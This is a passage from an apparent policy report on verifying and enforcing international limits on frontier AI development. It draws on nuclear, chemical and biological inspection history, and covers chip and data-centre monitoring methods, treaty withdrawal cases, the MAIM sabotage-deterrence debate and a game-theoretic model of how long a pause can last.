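The prediction is less convincing for a ceiling on training, because inspectors would not need to tell military from civilian models if the same limit applied to both. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to identify military ones. The ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would also give up civilian benefits, as such a ban would have.

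Even under a shared ceiling, inspectors would need some information about what chips were doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

Integration is the more serious obstacle. Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to be safer to inspect than military ones, and AI companies' data centres are civilian. But a data centre may also hold customers' records, military work, training methods and the parameters of finished models. Someone who copied a model's parameters could take the capability itself, which no naval inspector could do with a battleship.

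If AI proves decisive, both of the model's requirements become stricter. In the earlier example, raising B's value once armed from 8 to 9.5 increases the necessary detection probability from 0.38 to 0.54, even if inspectors learn nothing else. It also lowers the most that A can safely gain from conflict with an open B from 7.06 to 6.91. A compute agreement would therefore need inspectors who could confirm how much computation a data centre had done while learning very little about what it had computed.

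## Verification: how compliance is checked

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades under rules that limit what they may learn at the sites they visit. This kind of verification has five stages. A state declares what it has, and inspectors monitor it. If they find an anomaly, something that does not fit the declaration, the inspectorate judges whether the state has broken the agreement. Other governments then decide how to respond.

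### Detecting a violation and proving it

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. During the first inspections, the IAEA took samples at the separation plant, and laboratory analysis indicated several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. This was good evidence that the declaration was false, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether North Korea had hidden a few grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found that the country had broken its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply.

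A government may also detect a violation that it cannot prove to anyone else. American officials suspected by 1980 that a leak from a weapons site had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, but some of their evidence was secret and Soviet officials had an innocent explanation. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Other scientists could check that evidence, but it came 13 years after the leak.

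Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly demanding steps for handling ambiguous findings. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate a specific question, demand more intrusive checks, or ask for a temporary shutdown of the equipment concerned. Each step gives an innocent state a chance to clear itself before anyone accuses it.

### Material accounting, seals and cameras

The IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material, known as safeguards, start with material accounting. If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure only 102 kg, someone may have taken the missing 3 kg, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements could be wrong.

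Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall justifies an investigation. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kg and they investigate any shortfall above 5 kg, they will catch a diversion of 8 kg about 84 per cent of the time. They will also raise a false alarm at an honest plant 5 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 8 kg cuts false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but inspectors then miss half of the 8 kg diversions.

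False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the test is fairly good. If one of 100 plants is diverting 8 kg, the 5 kg threshold produces about five false alarms a year and at most one true one. An alarm then has only about a 15 per cent chance of being real, which is enough to justify asking questions but not announcing a violation.

The IAEA plans its inspections around two measures. The first, a significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for waste. The second, a timeliness goal, is the longest the agency wants a diversion of that amount to go unnoticed.

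| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals are shorter for material closer to being usable in a weapon. But the IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, so an inspector who met the one-month goal could still be too late.

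Inspectors cannot meet these goals if a state keeps them out. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. That is more than ten significant quantities. In November the agency reported that it had been unable to check the stock for five months.

Accounting is also less useful at very large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record movements between visits. If a seal is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again, but neither seals nor cameras stop a theft.

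### Looking for what a state has not declared

Accounting can verify only the material that inspectors know about. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same research centre. In response, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol is voluntary and is now in force in more than 140 states, which must declare uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, as well as nuclear material. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

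Environmental sampling can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, but the results can be hard to interpret. In 2003 inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. Two years later, after comparing the particles with samples from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that this was probably true of most of them. Iran had still broken its inspection agreement in other ways.

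### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which are a stronger tool in principle. Any member can request one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspectorate's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever used this right (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

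Governments have preferred narrower procedures, perhaps because they fear that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them and clear a guilty rival. After the Novichok attack in 2018, Britain invited the inspectorate to take samples. The inspectorate's laboratories confirmed which poison the attackers had used, but the inspectors did not say who was responsible.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Members that suspect a violation can call a meeting or complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. Members can also exchange annual declarations, but only about half do. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not to search for a secret stockpile.

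An inspectorate would help, but its inspectors would have to judge a laboratory's purpose from its equipment, records and staff. In nuclear accounting, a shortfall of 8 kg of plutonium matters because replacing it takes a large plant. Counting vials of bacteria would reveal little, since a laboratory can grow a new stock from a single vial.

### Confirming one fact while hiding others

Managed access rules let the host of an inspection protect unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. The host must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden does not violate the treaty.

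An information barrier similarly uses a machine to check a warhead without revealing its design. A detector and a small computer inside a closed box can measure the warhead's radiation and show only a green or red light. Green might mean that the object contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The inspectors have to trust that the light shows the true result, and the host has to trust that the box does not store the measurements. One solution is to build several identical boxes, use one chosen at random and let both sides take others apart. American, Russian and British scientists have worked on prototypes, but no treaty has yet used an information barrier to count warheads.

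Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked alike in their canisters, but the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, a difference the detectors could pick up from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent yet, because no measurement that experts generally accept can show in advance that a system will cause harm.

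### How many visits are enough

If one of 100 sites is cheating and inspectors visit ten different sites each month, chosen at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of visiting the cheating site in any month. The chance that they have visited it at least once after n months is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 47 per cent after six months and 72 per cent after twelve. Reaching 90 per cent in six months takes about 32 visits a month.

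These figures hold only if a visit always reveals the cheating. If a visit reveals it only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 26 per cent after six months and 46 per cent after twelve. Inspectors would then need to make about 64 visits a month to reach a 90 per cent chance in six months.

Inspectors visiting ten sites a month could cover all 100 in ten months if they never returned to one, but a site could then cheat safely after its visit. Using intelligence to narrow the search helps more. If it cuts the list to 25 sites, including the guilty one, ten visits a month give a 95 per cent chance of reaching the guilty site within six months. If inspectors have to search all 100 sites and the forbidden work takes only four months, the chance of reaching the guilty site in time is 34 per cent.

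### Six layers of AI verification

Researchers have adapted many of these methods to AI. Baker and colleagues assume that companies and governments would declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then need to answer four questions:

- Did the declared computation take place as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

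A well-informed cheat would choose the kind of violation inspectors were least likely to find. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation under each of three of the questions and a 20 per cent chance under the fourth, the cheat would face about a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

Baker and colleagues describe six groups of methods, or layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

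| Layer | What it could reveal | Available now | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip used | Early versions, probably open to attack | Secure designs that rivals can vet, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | Some components | Analysis methods; redesigned hardware for the strongest versions |
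| Power and other physical sensors | Computation that nobody declared | Basic sensors | Reliable estimates of the work behind a reading; secure computers to check records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know and choose to report | Yes | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Yes | The same |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, plans and purchases | Yes | Ways to convince third parties |

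Adding layers of verification helps only if they do not all fail together. Three independent layers that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation would have a combined chance of 87.5 per cent. If a shared weakness made all three miss the same violations, the combined chance would stay at 50 per cent.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out three goals for verification: locating chips, ruling out large training runs and making sure that safety tests are run on the right model. Most of the methods they review need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful because inspectors with physical access to data centres could do much of the same work sooner. Relying on inspectors would make an early agreement technically easier, but the more intrusive visits would make it harder to agree politically.

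### Counting chips and visiting data centres

The simplest measure is a register of who owns AI chips and where they are. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a register and physical counts of chips could each be ready in under a year. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced types. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory, check serial numbers at data centres and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips.

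Chips could later report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Scher and Thiergart think this would take two to four years to develop, and it would work only if nobody could copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

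*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as possible now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Governments could gain useful experience with verification by enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers video inspections, checks on whether a buyer's stated use fits its business, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to their customers. However, a buyer that wants more chips has a stronger reason to cooperate than a rival government with its own supply.

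### Checking what the chips computed

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. One way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model as training progresses, and inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random. For each stretch, they start from one saved copy, run the same code on the same data, and see whether they get approximately the next saved copy.

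The developer would not want to hand over its model, so the inspectors' work would need an information barrier. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides protect. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines. The developer would guard the building and check everything that left it, which ideally would be only a verdict on compliance.

Repeating the declared work cannot reveal work that a company left out, so inspectors would also compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 96 per cent of that time. The remaining 288,000 chip-hours could supply about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, the unexplained time would be enough within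 three months to exceed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed in their draft treaty, so even a 4 per cent gap could be too large for a limit that strict.

Physical sensors could reduce the uncertainty. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the chip's current while it was idle or running a small language model, and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

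This result is promising, though it comes from a single chip and a model far smaller than a frontier system. One false alarm cannot establish a reliable rate, but if each of a data centre's 10,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would need to combine readings from many chips before investigating. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the company while it made the recording.

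*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes another design, in which a gateway computes a hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would keep only the hashes, and the company would store the data. The inspectors could later pick a hash and have the company send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them.

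If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, inspectors who checked 3,200 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. Nobody has yet built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder approach that would reveal less. Data-centre operators could divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. But the restriction could hamper legitimate services that handle images or video.

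Chips that record their own work would give the most direct evidence. Nvidia and other companies already offer features meant to prove which program a chip is running while keeping the data secret, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a hostile state, because lone researchers on small budgets have broken similar protections. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a separate secure processor beside each existing chip in a tamper-proof case. They think this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

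### Staff interviews and national intelligence

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Real projects could keep secrets better than this, because governments can choose loyal staff and punish informers.

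Rewards and protection could make people more likely to report violations. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informers and their families. Inspectors could also interview people who would not come forward by themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit.

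National intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But an agency may refuse to share its sources, and other governments may suspect it of exaggerating. Inspectors can help by turning a secret tip into evidence that everyone can examine, as the IAEA tried to do in North Korea.

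All three methods could be available quickly, but they depend on people knowing what is going on. As AI systems take over more research, fewer employees may be able to notice a violation.

### Where confidence is weakest

Inspectors would have the most trouble with chips they did not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

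Satellites can help find large sites. An AI data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, usually has distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt figure on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Still, 10,000 H100s is far above the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would put any group of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. A group of 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the number that satellites can reliably find, could reach the treaty's training ceiling in about 29 days.

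This problem might shrink over time if governments tracked every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would then need to search only for chips made before the agreement, and those would gradually become outdated. Better algorithms would make the inspectors' job harder, because old chips could do more.

Small-scale use of existing models is also hard to check. Baker and colleagues describe methods that are mainly for large-scale computing, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous on a smaller scale. Inspectors could watch a company's own data centres, but not every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

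Research may be even harder to detect, because it can take little computing power. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers often need more compute to find out which ones matter.

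Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including AI tools that review a company's code and inspectors who work permanently in its offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher's measures would work best at known companies. For everyone else, he relies partly on deterrence. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth would take 10 to 100 years. He calls the estimate speculative, and AI systems that could do the research themselves would make it less reliable.

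## Enforcement, withdrawal and how long an agreement can last

An inspector who proves a violation cannot end it. Someone else has to make the violator stop, and without a central authority there are three candidates:

- The injured party can resume its own forbidden programme or attack the violator's. This is called self-help.
- A coalition of states can impose sanctions, for instance by refusing to trade with the violator or lend it money.
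- The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise force. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members.

Sanctions work badly if an important trading partner doesn't join them. Suppose a forbidden weapon is worth $40 billion to a state that gains $60 billion from foreign trade. A complete embargo would cost the state more than the weapon is worth. But if a neighbour that accounts for half of those gains keeps trading, the embargo costs only $30 billion, and the state builds the weapon.

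Great powers are even harder to punish. In his study of AI agreements, Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also mentions proposals for signatories to hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a violator's work by withholding its key. That would be much faster than sanctions, but a government could also use its key to blackmail a rival that had done nothing wrong.

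### North Korea and the NPT

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to visit its suspected waste sites, and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the country's plutonium facilities, but a war could have killed a great many people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The United States instead promised fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production.

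That deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but the last day of its notice period in 1993. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal, but this has made little practical difference. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

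The UN Security Council began to punish North Korea only once it had a nuclear weapon, which made attacking it far more dangerous. Later sanctions restricted North Korea's coal exports and fuel imports, but China, by far its largest trading partner, did not want the government to collapse and enforced the sanctions unevenly. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions.

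### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty lawfully. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice and said the treaty prevented his government from defending Americans against missiles launched by terrorists or "rogue" states. The treaty let each party judge for itself whether extraordinary events justified leaving, so Russia could object to the withdrawal but not block it.

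Russia responded with measures of its own. In June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, it abandoned START II, which had not yet entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia had plenty of time to respond, because the first American interceptors did not enter their silos until 2004, and a few dozen of them could not have stopped an attack by more than a thousand warheads. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences. Six months' notice was ample because missile defences took years to deploy, but it might not be enough for a technology that could become decisive within months.

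### Iran from the 2015 deal to restored sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. American officials estimated that Iran needed two or three months to make enough material for one bomb, and that the limits would lengthen this to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

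Under the deal's "snapback" rule, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and many large European firms pulled out. Iran, now the injured party, began exceeding the limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, but this did not win back the trade it had lost.

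On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, without authorisation from the Security Council. The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. They also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors could no longer check its enriched uranium.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, two months before the rule was due to expire. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called their return legally void. Under the rule, Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they could still refuse to enforce them.

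### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme before it had produced a weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten a rival's superintelligence project in a similar way. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The argument depends on these premises:

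1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and would also fear that the builder might lose control of it.
3. They would therefore rather risk a confrontation than let the project succeed.
4. They would be able to disrupt it, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile chip supplies and companies with weak security.
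5. The builder would accept limits on its AI rather than risk a war.

A rival's sabotage could start with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against other assets. The rival could stop escalating as soon as the builder backed down.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this difference answers two common objections to MAIM. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if the victim would never learn who sabotaged the project.

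### Detection

Critics doubt that rivals could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that states would also struggle to recognise the threshold of superintelligence in time. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a rival could watch a project and still misjudge how dangerous its models were.

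Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects anyway, and that large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Their reply is a good answer to doubts about finding a large project, but it is less convincing about monitoring the work inside one, because the same data centre can run ordinary services or automated research.

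### Red lines

Hendrycks and colleagues' clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that companies will automate their research gradually, so no single step may seem serious enough to justify an attack. The last stage could also take only days or weeks.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the country's power grid. But the move from AI-assisted to fully automated research might look like ordinary business, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

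MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily and would have longer to respond, but they would also have to forbid AI systems that might be harmless and useful.

### Whether sabotage would deter or escalate

A threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage would probably work. Suppose a project costs 10 and superintelligence would be worth 100. If sabotage cuts the chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent, the project is still worth 20 on average, more than it costs, so the builder goes ahead. To deter the builder, sabotage would have to push the chance below 10 per cent. MIRI thinks attacks would usually cause only delays. Developers can go back to an earlier version of a model, and they would probably stop an attack on their hardware before it came close to reaching all of the chips.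 MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a determined builder. Defending against sabotage would take some of the builder's money and time, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. If the builder still refused to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions before they considered harsher measures.

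Those measures could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China might decide that American superintelligence was less dangerous than nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

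Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that states should agree on an escalation ladder and avoid hardening their projects in provocative ways. But a data centre that a foreign government can easily sabotage may also be easy for criminals to rob. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that states are willing to attack a dangerous project early, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could.

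*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's project well enough and could sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that could give states a reason to accept inspections and enforceable limits.

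### Why a pause leaves less time to respond

Under a treaty, states could respond to cheating by resuming their own AI development instead of attacking someone else's. That works only within the response window. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that this window would shrink during a pause even if both sides obeyed.

In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

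During the pause, neither country makes its AI more capable, but each country's compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower that decides to cheat a year later can do its own research twice as fast. It then needs only 8.6 months to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, in expected findings a month | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
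|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, both countries race and get 1 each, so by month 24 they would do better to race than to pay for the monitoring.

### From a 6.89-month window to an 18.9-month limit

Gan assumes the following payoffs before either country pays for monitoring:

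- 2.5 if both pause;
- 3.2 for advancing alone if the rival does not respond in time;
- 1 if both race;
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If monitors catch a cheat in time, its rival restarts and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2. If the chance of catching it in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, so pausing is at least as good when q is 0.32 or more.

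Monitors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, so their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 0.32 when mw is 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher rate to reach the same chance.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, and m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window lasts at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months after the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain by pausing instead of racing.

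The standard is low, because with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even at the start, the most monitoring both countries would pay for leaves a cheater with a 51 per cent chance of success. Those odds might satisfy a government that weighs the payoffs exactly as Gan does, but not one that worries about a reckless rival.

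### How an agreement could last longer

Gan first considers an agreement that also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research. In his simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by 32 per cent. He applies the same reduction to the risk assumed in the payoffs, lowering it from 10 to 6.8 per cent. A joint pause is then worth about 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring. The shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation can last until month 25.5.

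Halving the cost of monitoring, without matched safety research, extends the limit to 31.8 months. The countries can afford twice as much monitoring, so a window of only 3.45 months is enough. The follower's catch-up time is still longer than that at month 31.8, but from then on the 36-month pause will end before a country that cheats can catch up, so the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost of monitoring would prevent an agreement from the start, because the window would have to last 13.8 months and it is only 12 months long at the start.

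The original limit of 18.9 months also falls if the leader needs time to restart after discovering a violation. It drops to 14.8 months with a one-month delay and to 10.9 months with a two-month delay.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan assumed the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Much of the calibration comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including the follower's lag, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The 18.9-month limit illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

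Gan's main example probably overstates how long an agreement with China could last, because it assumes that China's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. If China did its own research about twice as fast and learned correspondingly less from the leader, the limit on the agreement's length would be 8 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could not make an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper. Gan also fixes the leader's window at 12 months. If the window shrank as compute grew, the limit could fall to 12.4 months.

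The threat to restart may not be credible either. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the figure in Gan's simulation is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first do better to keep waiting. Safety research would make racing less dangerous over time, so the threat would become credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation would be possible only from then until month 10.4.

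Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the security risk of inspection, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. Including that risk would probably shorten the limits and could rule out an agreement, as doubling the cost of monitoring already does.

Compute growth is also an assumption, and a treaty could change it. If governments stopped adding chips during the pause, the follower's catch-up time in this model would stop shrinking. Plan A would need a measure like this, or much cheaper monitoring, because its full pause is meant to last five years.

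### What existing treaties say about leaving

An agreement can also expire, or end because a member withdraws. In July 2026, Finke compared the terms of eight treaties or groups of treaties.

| Treaty | Planned length | Notice to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| START and New START | 15 years; 10 years plus up to 5 | Six months; three months | Nobody, though Russia suspended New START |
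| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 and so ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | North Korea, disputed |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | Nobody |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
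| Paris Agreement on climate change | No end date | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |

(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three.)

None of these treaties defines when its purpose is complete and its restrictions can end. That makes sense for a ban on germ weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But most supporters of a limit on AI want to lift it once researchers know how to build more powerful systems safely.

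### When to relax the limits on AI

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria, which he tentatively ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: whether the condition reflects the real danger.
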